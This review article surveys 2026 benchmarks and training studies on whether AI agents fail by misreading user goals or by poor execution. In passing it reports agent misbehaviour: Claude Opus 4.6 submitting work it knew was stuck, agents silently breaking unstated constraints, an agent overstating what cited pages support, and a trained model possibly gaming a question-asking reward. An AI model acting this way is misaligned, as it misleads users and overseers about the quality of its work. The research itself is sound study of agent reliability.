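Researchers can see from records of real use that an agent misread a request, but not whether it would have succeeded if it had understood. To find out, they can give agents the same task twice, once with a request that states everything and once with a request that leaves something out or words it differently. The files, tools and checks stay the same, so a drop in the score should come from the change in the request. Liu and colleagues compared complete and partial instructions this way.

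Suppose an agent completes 90% of a set of travel bookings when the request states everything and 45% when it doesn't. If the agent always fails when it misunderstands, and otherwise does as well as before, then

success with the partial request = chance of understanding × success with the complete request

so the agent understood half of the partial requests. Neither assumption is safe. An agent that misunderstands may still get the right result by luck. The new request may also make the steps harder, for example by adding a budget, and then part of the drop is a failure of execution.

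A good test must also give the agent some way to find the missing information, because otherwise even a perfect agent would fail. Researchers need to run each version several times, since an agent's results vary by chance.

### Noticing a gap and asking about it

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks from existing tests and put three to five gaps in each task. Some gaps were missing facts, such as the time limit in a request to count "quick pit stops". Others were ambiguities or contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that named southern ones.

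The agent can see most of the gaps only after it has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11% of the gaps when it could read the database requests but not look at the databases, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases.

The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, which is a language model with a list of the gaps. If a question is about one of them, the colleague supplies the missing fact. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts:

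| Model | Database, complete request | Database, with gaps | Programming, complete request | Programming, with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These models could carry out most of the work, so poor execution cannot explain such large drops. But the way the researchers selected tasks made the drops larger. They kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model could solve it reliably when given the missing information. This removed every task that a sensible guess would have solved, and in ordinary use a sensible guess is often good enough.

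An agent also had to fill every gap to solve a task. If it had an independent 80% chance of detecting each gap, it would find all four gaps in a typical task only 41% of the time. The share of gaps that agents resolved by asking is therefore more informative than the share of tasks solved. It ranged from 14% to 61% for the database tasks and from 24% to 36% for the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many standard programming solutions that they use one without detecting that the task requires something else.

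An agent can notice a gap without acting on it. The GPT models usually carried on with a false belief. In 45% of the cases that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Newer models do much better. In December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% |
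| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% |

The ranking's measure is unlabelled, but the figures look like the share of all 300 tasks each model solved. Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher in this ranking than the 24% it got across both kinds of task in the original study, so comparisons with that study are rough.

Scale Labs gives no scores for the newer models with complete requests. But since no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks, Muse Wonder 1.0 can be losing at most about 20 points to gaps in the requests. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 51 points on the database tasks and 60 on the programming tasks. So most of this drop has disappeared within a year, at least for the best models.

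Reluctance to ask probably explains part of the original gap. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tried the tasks on commercial coding agents in May. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% with its normal settings. When given a new question tool and told that it must ask or fail, it solved 53% and asked an average of 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5. An agent that couldn't recognise the gaps would not have gained so much from being told to ask about them.

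The same approach worked less well for Claude Code, which rose from 3% to at most 15%. A rule against inferring answers from the existing code worked better. This rule helps in a test where the code never contains the answer. In ordinary work the code often does, so the rule would make an agent tiresome.

HiL-Bench therefore tests only part of goal inference. The agent has to recognise that it cannot work something out, and it gets no credit for inferring a person's goal from their files or behaviour.

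### The same task from different people

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept 74 web tasks fixed and varied who was asking. About half the tasks required finding information on live websites, and the rest required actions, such as ordering food or sending an email, on copies of real sites. GPT-5.6 Terra played 44 people, including experts, older adults, young adults and busy professionals. It read the original instruction and the person's profile, then wrote the request as that person might. The agent saw only this request and could ask up to five questions.

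In one task, a simulated retiree who wanted to hire a freelancer added that they wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything. Other simulated people left out a website's name or described what they wanted only loosely.

Across nine models, the average share of requirements met fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewritten ones. The drop was similar for recent models, from 0.675 to 0.434 for GPT-6 Astra and from 0.678 to 0.467 for Claude Opus 5.5. Scores were highest for experts' requests, at 0.504, and lowest for older adults' requests, at 0.402.

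This looks like strong evidence that agents can do the tasks but don't understand the people. The causes are less clear. Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 cases in which an agent did worse with a rewritten request than with the original:

| Main cause | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent worked on what the person asked for but got something wrong | 59.9% |
| The person never mentioned a requirement | 17.1% |
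| The person had asked the agent to stop before the final step | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped early for another reason | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored something the person had mentioned | 2.1% |

Unstated requirements were the main cause in only about a sixth of the cases, although the share was higher for older adults (22.9%) than for experts (6.2%). The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is following what the user said throughout a long sequence of actions.

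That may be right, but the researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the largest category can include both misreading the goal and poor execution. In one case, a user wanted a simple dinner based on a shop's buy-one-get-one-free offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage, and the simulated user rated this two out of five. The agent might have misunderstood what the user meant by a simple dinner, or it might have understood and planned a bad one.

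Chance also accounts for some of these cases, because the comparison used one scored run for each combination of model, task and person. If an agent succeeds at a pass-or-fail task 69% of the time, whoever asks, then in about 21% of pairs of runs it will succeed with the original request and fail with the rewritten one by chance. Such cases would often be counted in the largest category.

The scoring makes the drop look worse than it was. If a cautious user asked for a draft and the agent stopped after writing it, the agent had done its job, but the check for the original task still counted a failure. Satisfaction fell as well, though, from an average of 4.04 out of five for the original requests to between 3.10 and 3.59 for the four groups, so the scoring cannot be the whole explanation. (Satisfaction has its own problems. The simulated users initially thought the agent had finished 56%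 of the failed action tasks, and this fell to 27% after they saw what had changed on the site.)

The researchers then tried two remedies with GPT-6 Astra. Giving it the user's profile slightly reduced its score on information tasks and had no clear effect on action tasks. Requiring it to ask at least one question before acting didn't help either. It scored 0.421, compared with 0.434 before. This fits the main experiment, where only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out.

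Another useful comparison would be to test agents on a request in each person's own words that kept every requirement and added none. If agents still did badly, the cause would be unfamiliar wording. If they did well, the cause would be the requirements people had left out or added.

### What a robot can fill in

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, controlled more precisely what a request left out. They studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce a robot's movements. Their main results come from testing one such model, π0.5, on 120 simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each version of each task.

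For a task such as putting a banana in a bowl, the requests might look like this. The success rates are averages over all the tasks:

| Request | What the robot has to work out | Success | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl | Nothing | 38.0% | – |
| Put the yellow fruit in the container | Which objects the person means | 35.2% | 2.8 points |
| The banana should be in the bowl | What action to take | 33.5% | 4.5 points |
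| I don't want the banana left out | What result the person wants | 22.8% | 15.2 points |

When the request named the action but left out the objects and destinations, success fell by 11.1 points. The drop was more than five times as large when the robot had to infer the intended result. A robot can see which fruit is yellow, but it may not be able to tell from the scene where someone likes to keep it.

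Even with complete instructions, the robot failed 62% of the time. By the formula above, it understood about 60% of the requests that expressed only an intent, but it could carry out only 38% of the requests it understood. This test is good evidence that inferring intent is harder than inferring an action or an object, but it doesn't show that inferring intent is harder than carrying out the request.

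Xu and Wu also studied execution separately, using two changes that gave the robot no new information about the goal. First, they gave it complete instructions one at a time instead of all at once. On tasks with several steps, this raised the success rate of another model, π0-FAST, from 8.2% to 19.5%. Second, they returned the arm to its starting position between steps, which added a further 11.8 points for π0.5.

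These models had also learned from short, repetitive commands, so a sentence that expresses a wish is unfamiliar to them even when its meaning is easy to infer. A general language model could probably rewrite many of these wishes as commands, which might remove much of the 15-point drop.

In the same study, fifty participants watched videos of 15 tasks and wrote down what they would tell another person to do. Their instructions averaged 9.1 words for tasks with one step and 15.8 words for tasks with three or more. For the longer tasks, they described about a fifth as many separate actions as the task required. People say "put all the yellow things in the left bin" and expect the listener to work out the steps.

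Robots had trouble with this kind of summary even when it was unambiguous. Describing the objects as a set lowered success by 10.4 points compared with listing every action. That drop is hard to classify as misreading the goal or failing the steps, because splitting a known goal into steps is usually part of planning. The researchers also generated the instructions in these trials from fixed patterns instead of using the participants' own sentences.

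### Missing and ambiguous information

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of missing information in computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or transcribing audio. Each of its 48 tasks has seven versions. One is complete, and each of the others makes one element ambiguous or leaves it out. That element is the goal, the context (which includes the files and sources to use) or the constraints (limits on what the agent may do). For example, a request to count the lines in a file becomes a request for a suitable summary when the goal is ambiguous. When the goal is missing, the request identifies the file but not what to produce.

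The researchers ran five models with each of four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

| Version of the request | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
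| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The gaps caused different kinds of failure. Without a clear goal, agents usually didn't finish the task. Without clear context, they used much more text, probably because they had to search for the right source and compare the candidates. Without clear constraints, they finished about as often as before but broke the rules, which a user who looked only at the result might never notice.

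The 0% success rate with missing constraints is easy to misinterpret because the researchers still checked the agents against rules they had removed from the request. Some of these rules, such as not opening a file of passwords, may have been easy to guess. But an agent that breaks a rule it had no way of knowing hasn't misread the goal, and a person might have broken it too.

Agents that asked a question never got an answer, so asking often led to failure. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took every run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result on the complete request. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing. It rose only to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about them. The estimate is generous, since it assumes that one question gets the agent all the information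 it needs.

The rankings are some of the best evidence that handling gaps in a request and carrying out steps are different abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best with complete requests but came fourth and fifth out of five on average when something was missing or ambiguous. DeepSeek V4 Pro was last with complete requests and first when the goal was missing. Unanswered questions don't seem to explain the reversal, because the models' average order stayed the same under the more generous estimate. However, the rankings don't show which ability is harder.

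### When the steps cause more trouble

In other tests, agents lose more points for doing the task badly than for misunderstanding what people need. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as comparing products and planning trips. For each task, at least three people worked out what a good answer would contain, including things a user would expect but not ask for, such as cold-weather advice for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota.

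Even the best agents, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and with Fable 5.1, fully met the standard in only 54.5% of the tasks. The researchers divided each answer into components, such as a table or a recommendation, and found the main reason whenever a component got less than full marks. The table compares four of the strongest agents with six cheap ones:

| Reason for losing marks | Strongest agents, per 100 components | Cheap agents, per 100 components |
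|---|---|---|
| Missed an implicit need | 16.5 | 22.3 |
| Poor research | 29.5 | 32.5 |
| Poor delivery, such as inconsistent files | 11.3 | 21.4 |

The strongest agents lost marks for research almost twice as often as for implicit needs. Their most common research error was claiming more than the cited page supported. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 suggested that a bookshop reward people for referring new newsletter readers, with rewards ranging from a public mention to store credit. The page it cited supported only the public mention.

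In 9.0 of the 16.5 cases of missed needs, the agent had come across the important point but didn't report it clearly. One user wanted wage figures for software developers. GPT-6.1 Sol discovered that the official figures also included software testers but left this out of its answer. Counting such cases as poor delivery rather than misunderstanding would reduce implicit needs to 7.5 cases and raise delivery to 20.3. But the agent may have left the point out because it didn't realise that the user needed it, so the researchers' classification is also defensible.

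In the other 7.5 cases, the agent never looked into the need. One user planned to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it to holidaymakers. GPT-6 Sol analysed the market without checking whether local rules allowed short-term rentals. It clearly failed to consider the user's higher-level goal, since good market figures are no use to someone who cannot legally rent out the cabin.

These counts don't show how likely an agent is to fail on a particular kind of difficulty. Almost every component needs research, but many may have no important unstated need. If only a third had one, the strongest agents would miss it in about half of those. The study also left out personal preferences that the user hadn't expressed, which are often the hardest to infer. Most of the strongest agents' deductions were also small, with 72% leaving a score of four out of five.

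*π-Bench* includes unstated preferences, and its leading models handled them about as well as the rest of the task. It has 100 tasks for five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a trainee lawyer. The proactivity score is the share of unstated needs that the agent either met without help or asked about. The completeness score is the share of checklist items that the finished work satisfied.

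| Model | Proactivity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4% | 52.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 61.6% |

The averages combine very different results from different kinds of work. In legal handovers, where one person prepares a case for another, models averaged 84.1% for completeness but only 38.1% for proactivity. They could write the documents but often failed to mention missing papers or next steps. In drug design and similar work, models scored higher on proactivity (84.9%) than on completeness (68.0%), perhaps because scientific constraints are easier to infer from the files than a colleague's expectations.

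Similar scores don't mean the two skills are equally difficult. The simulated user eventually supplied anything the agent had missed, so an agent could complete the task without anticipating anything, as Kimi K2.5 often did. The researchers also wrote the list of needs and the checklist separately, and easier items on either list would have changed how the two scores compared.

In one experiment, researchers removed earlier sessions that contained relevant information about the user, then repeated the same final task. Across the three models tested, proactivity fell by an average of 9.5 points and completeness by 2.5. An agent's ability to anticipate needs therefore depends partly on how much it knows about the person, and a low score may reflect a lack of evidence more than poor reasoning. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may give different results.

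*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) reports the clearest case of failed execution. The researchers gave small models 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the user's home store. To separate planning from execution, they also supplied correct plans based on experts' notes. Even with these plans, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%.

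GPT-5 nano's mistakes were often basic. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the web addresses it tried to open didn't lead to a working page. The models had a clear instruction and a correct plan, so misreading the user's goal can explain few of these failures.

But the tasks had no hidden purpose, so the study compares execution with planning, not with goal inference. It also tested small models from 2025. Current agents handle websites much better, although the research errors in EverydayBench suggest that even strong agents have trouble using what they find there.

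### What the percentages can show

In the tests that varied the request, we can compare how often agents failed with a complete request and how much more often they failed after the request changed:

| Test | Shortfall with the complete request | Further loss with the changed request |
|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench, database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 points | 51 points |
| AM-Bench, missing goal | 24 points | 64 points |
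| PersonaCUABench, average of nine models | 31 points | 25 points |
| Robot tasks, intent only | 62 points | 15 points |

Goals look much harder than steps at the top of the table and much easier at the bottom, largely because of how the researchers chose the tasks. Trinh and colleagues selected tasks that models could do with complete information but not by guessing, which made the left figure small and the right one large. The robot tasks were difficult no matter how clear the description was. In any of these tests, longer tasks would increase the left figure and vaguer requests would increase the right.

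Comparing separate tests is even less reliable, because the result depends on which test is used to measure execution. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* shows the best agents solving about 99% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of fully specified programming tasks, and 80% of HiL-Bench, which suggests that recognising gaps is harder than programming. But the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on paid remote work, is only 21%. Using that score instead would suggest that execution is harder, although some of those failures may also come from misreading what the client wanted.

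Comparisons within one test are more useful. They can show that a missing goal hurts performance more than an ambiguous one, or that a model handles complete requests well but partial ones poorly. They can also show progress between models, such as GPT-6 Astra solving nearly seven times as many HiL-Bench tasks as GPT-5.4 did.

The human effort needed to fix a failure might be a better common measure. A misread goal may take one sentence to correct if the user notices it early, or days of work if the user notices only after the agent has finished. The effort needed to fix a failed step can vary just as much. Two equal failure rates could therefore mean very different amounts of work for the user.

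The use of simulated people also limits what these results can show about real ones. A language model played the colleague in HiL-Bench and the users in PersonaCUABench and π-Bench, while agents in AM-Bench had nobody to answer them. Li and colleagues cite a study that replaced the simulated users in another test with 451 real people. The simulated users had been wordier and more polite than the real people, and had given more complete information at the start. Agents may therefore have more trouble with real people's requests than some of these tests suggest. But a real colleague would rarely answer a slightly misdirected question with "irrelevant question", and might volunteer the missing fact.

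## How training treats execution and goal inference differently

OpenAI's Codex could recognise many of the gaps in the HiL-Bench tasks but rarely asked about them unless it had to. This may be because developers train agents largely on work that a program can check, which rewards them for carrying out steps but rarely for working out what is missing.

### What an automatic test rewards

In reinforcement learning with automatic tests, a model attempts the same task several times and a program checks each result. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in the better attempts. A common method, GRPO, scores each attempt as

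(its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If the request is complete and four attempts pass, those four score +1 and the others −1 after the rewards are normalised across the eight attempts. Asking a question cannot improve an attempt's score, because the request already contains everything the tests require.

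Suppose someone removes a requirement from the request but keeps the test for it. If all eight attempts fail, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing. If one passes by guessing, it scores about +2.6, which encourages guessing. Scale Labs similarly objects that on ordinary benchmarks, an agent that silently guesses can score as well as one that asks.

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of rewarding only task success. The researchers trained an open model, Seed-OSS-36B, to find the functions that needed changing in a software project and to answer research questions. The requests were vague, and each simulated user had a preference about how the agent interacted with them, such as the format of its messages. The researchers also trained a version with extra rewards for sparing the user effort and following their preferences.

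| Score out of 100 | Before training | Rewarded for task success only | All three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding functions: task success | 38.6 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Finding functions: low effort for the user | 43.7 | 42.5 | 75.6 |
| Finding functions: followed preferences | 69.1 | 57.4 | 89.3 |
| Research: task success | 18.2 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| Research: low effort for the user | 37.6 | 39.6 | 47.7 |
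| Research: followed preferences | 64.8 | 48.2 | 76.9 |

When trained with the task-only reward, the model got better at the tasks but worse at following preferences. Its compliance with one formatting preference fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. Improving at the tasks didn't require this drop, since the version trained with all three rewards did them about as well. But these preferences were stated, so the drop shows that the model became less responsive to the user, not necessarily that it got worse at inferring unstated goals.

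### Rating one reply at a time

Many requests have no automatic test, so developers often collect people's ratings of replies and train the model to produce highly rated ones. Someone who rates a single reply may prefer an answer that looks complete over a clarifying question, because the question hasn't led to anything useful yet.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code but makes several assumptions, such as that common words should be removed. The other asks what the user needs. A language model judging helpfulness preferred the first reply, although the code in that reply was wrong. The example shows how scoring single replies can go wrong, but not how often human raters make the same mistake.

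CollabLLM instead scores a reply by what happens later in the conversation. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reward is the average over these continuations of

task score − cost of the text the user has to read and write + score for engagement

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of being right if it answers immediately and an 80% chance if it asks a question first, with a penalty of 0.1 for asking. Answering immediately earns 0.4 on average. Asking earns nothing if training scores only the correctness of the first reply, but it earns 0.7 on average (0.8 minus the penalty) if training scores how the conversation ends.

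Wu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model this way and compared it with the original model and with the original model told to ask questions:

| Task | Original | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (similarity to a target article) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming (tests passed) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

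The paper describes this as an 18.5% improvement over the model told to ask. That figure is relative, and the absolute gains were about two to four points.

The trained model also asked more unnecessary clarifying questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but it answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. At those rates, it would choose correctly between asking and answering more often than the original model only if about a third or more of the questions were ambiguous. That threshold would be lower if wrong guesses did more harm than unnecessary clarifying questions.

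In a study of 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people took 10.4% less time. Some complained that it asked for information they had already given.

### Paying for well-aimed questions

Rewarding every question would teach an agent to ask too many, so Sun and colleagues made part of the reward depend on how easily the user can answer. The agent gains 0.05 if the user can answer all its questions from what they already had in mind. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require work, such as reading code. Without this part of the reward, the agent asked more and more questions that were hard to answer.

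After training with the full reward, the agent asked at least one question in every function-finding task with a vague request, up from half of them, but still seldom asked when the request was complete. On full software repairs, which it had not trained on, its success rate with vague requests rose from 29% to about 36%. With precise requests, its success rate fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%.

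Thirty-three people with programming experience then tried the agents and gave the trained agent an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent solved 71% of the problems and the original solved 70%, so the trained agent's higher score probably came from how it interacted with them. Some participants found its questions excessive or generic, though.

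Trinh and colleagues at Scale Labs used a simpler reward to train Qwen3 32B on HiL-Bench tasks. The model gained 0.3 for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had found. If the model asked five questions and found three of a task's four gaps, it would get 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45. A model that asked nothing would get 0.

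They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of both kinds. Both versions found more gaps and asked fewer irrelevant questions. They also solved more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on solving them. The improvement carried over from databases to programming and in the other direction, but it was smaller there.

The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. It could also have learned that asking tends to increase its reward. With four gaps, finding a new one adds 0.55 to the reward in total, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. Every training task had at least three gaps, so asking often was a good strategy. The improvement in relevance suggests that the model learned more than to ask often. A fairer test would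 include tasks with no gaps, where the model should ask no questions.

Developers can also reward goal inference without directly rewarding questions. MindZero rewards guesses about a person's mind when those guesses explain the person's actions, and CLEAT learns which questions change the outcome.

### Training on labelled intentions

Another option is to give the model examples in which someone has already labelled the intention. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) combines 49 existing datasets into multiple-choice questions about why someone said or wrote something. The subjects range from banking enquiries to the reasons for citing a scientific paper. The dataset has 262,759 training examples, a main test of 12,909 questions and a harder one of 470.

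| System | Main test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 38.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 70.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 37.7 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 69.7 | 30.0 |
| Best commercial model | below 60 | 21.5 |
| Random guessing | – | 15.2 |
| People (estimate) | 81.1 | 81.1 |

After training, a four-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Most of the 20 untrained models did worse than random guessing on the harder test. This is less worrying because the researchers built that test from questions that every open model had got wrong. The estimate of human performance comes from the original datasets, not from people answering these 470 questions.

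Much of the gain seems to come from learning how each dataset labels intentions. When the researchers left one of the twelve subject areas out of the training, the smaller model improved by an average of only about six points in that area on the main test, and by less than 2.2 points in half of the areas. The general ability to infer intentions therefore improved much less than the headline scores did. The labels also describe immediate purposes, so a model could learn all of them without learning to infer the higher-level goals behind them.

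### The simulated user's hidden goal

Training an agent by conversation takes thousands of exchanges with a user who has a goal, and a language model nearly always plays that user. In CollabLLM, the simulated user's hidden goal is an existing article, programming problem or mathematics problem. Sun and colleagues use the original request, before another model removed details from it. In HiL-Bench, trained annotators choose what to hide. In each case, the complete goal is fixed and written down before the conversation starts, so the agent learns to recover existing text, even though the users who most need help often have no such text in mind.

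Simulated users also tend to be more cooperative, consistent and clear than real people, so an agent can learn to do well with them without getting better at helping people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training copies of the same small assistant and changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user, and the other was the same model after further training on what people had written in real chatbot conversations.

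In blind comparisons by 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing user beat the untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic user won 58.1% of the time. Yet the first assistant's score with its own simulated user had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, so testing only in simulation would have suggested that the training had worked.

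Giving the simulated user varied personalities helped somewhat. Using a larger model to play the user helped only when the researchers had trained that model on real conversations. Better general ability may therefore make a simulated user more fluent without making it more like a person.

This makes CollabLLM's results harder to interpret, because its simulated user was also a role-playing model. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, since Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant and scored each reply by simulating how the conversation might continue, while Suh and colleagues scored whole conversations. CollabLLM's study with people is still evidence that training with a role-playing user can work, but other developers can't assume that it will.

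Real users also lose patience and change their minds. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) built a test with simulated users who do both. Each question uses up some of the user's patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more. When too little patience is left for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows. The user may also change goals without saying so, sometimes because the agent's question made them reconsider.

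| Setting | Success without asking | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Retail customer service | 49.9% | 71.6% |
| Airline customer service | 46.6% | 59.5% |

Asking questions helped in every setting, but no method uncovered even half of the hidden requirements on average. In nearly half of the best method's successes in online shopping, the agent had not found out everything the user wanted. A training reward based only on the final result would treat these the same as successes in which it had.

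Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from a working agent product. Of the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between the request and the user's intention. These sessions needed more tool calls and received lower ratings.

### Developers' written guidance

AI companies also describe in writing how their models should interpret requests. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic distinguishes what a user immediately wants, the deeper aim behind it, and the unstated standards a good answer should meet. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options. Someone who asks Claude to fix a bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but doesn't have to fix them. Claude also shouldn't switch to another programming language, even if the user hasn't ruled that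 out.

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly tells its models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. They should lean towards making a sensible guess and stating their assumptions when a request is trivial, and towards asking when a mistake could be serious. This resembles a qualitative value-of-information calculation.

Such guidance can influence training if a company uses it to write examples or grade replies. It makes the aim clearer, but the grader still has to work out what the user wanted. A grader that saw only the request for a retry module would probably approve the code that charged customers twice.

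### Whether general capability is enough

The rival explanation is that goal inference needs no special reward, because more capable models will do it better anyway. The best evidence is the rapid rise in HiL-Bench scores within a year. Kunievsky (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, also found that larger models usually responded more to a request's meaning and less to its wording. But that study covered only five Llama and Gemma models, and the gains from size were uneven and often modest.

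Progress between versions has been uneven too. GPT-5.5 asked about 53% of the HiL-Bench gaps, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 asked about 50%, hardly more than the 49% for Claude Opus 4.6. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tests of unstated requirements, GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5. If these scores depended mainly on general capability, we would expect them to rise more steadily.

The HiL-Bench scores cannot settle the question, because nobody outside the companies knows how they trained the newer models. Two thirds of the benchmark's tasks are public, and a developer could easily have trained on similar ones. If so, the rapid rise in scores would support the explanation based on training rewards. A more informative experiment would be to train models of several sizes, each with and without a reward for finding gaps, and check whether the reward makes less difference in larger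 models.

Scale argues that no model, however capable, can infer context that exists only in someone's head. A more capable model may still detect that something is missing, or find a clue that a weaker one misses. People also have trouble with ambiguous requests. According to NeuronFeed, MIT researchers found that people identified the intended task 48% of the time, compared with 22% to 32% for the models tested. Further training helped the models but did not close the gap.

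The explanation based on checking is strongest for questions and stated preferences, where changing the reward clearly changed what agents did. It explains goal inference in general less well, because part of the difference is only the effort of writing down hidden requirements so that a program can check them. Writing them down doesn't help with a higher-level goal that the person has never put into words.
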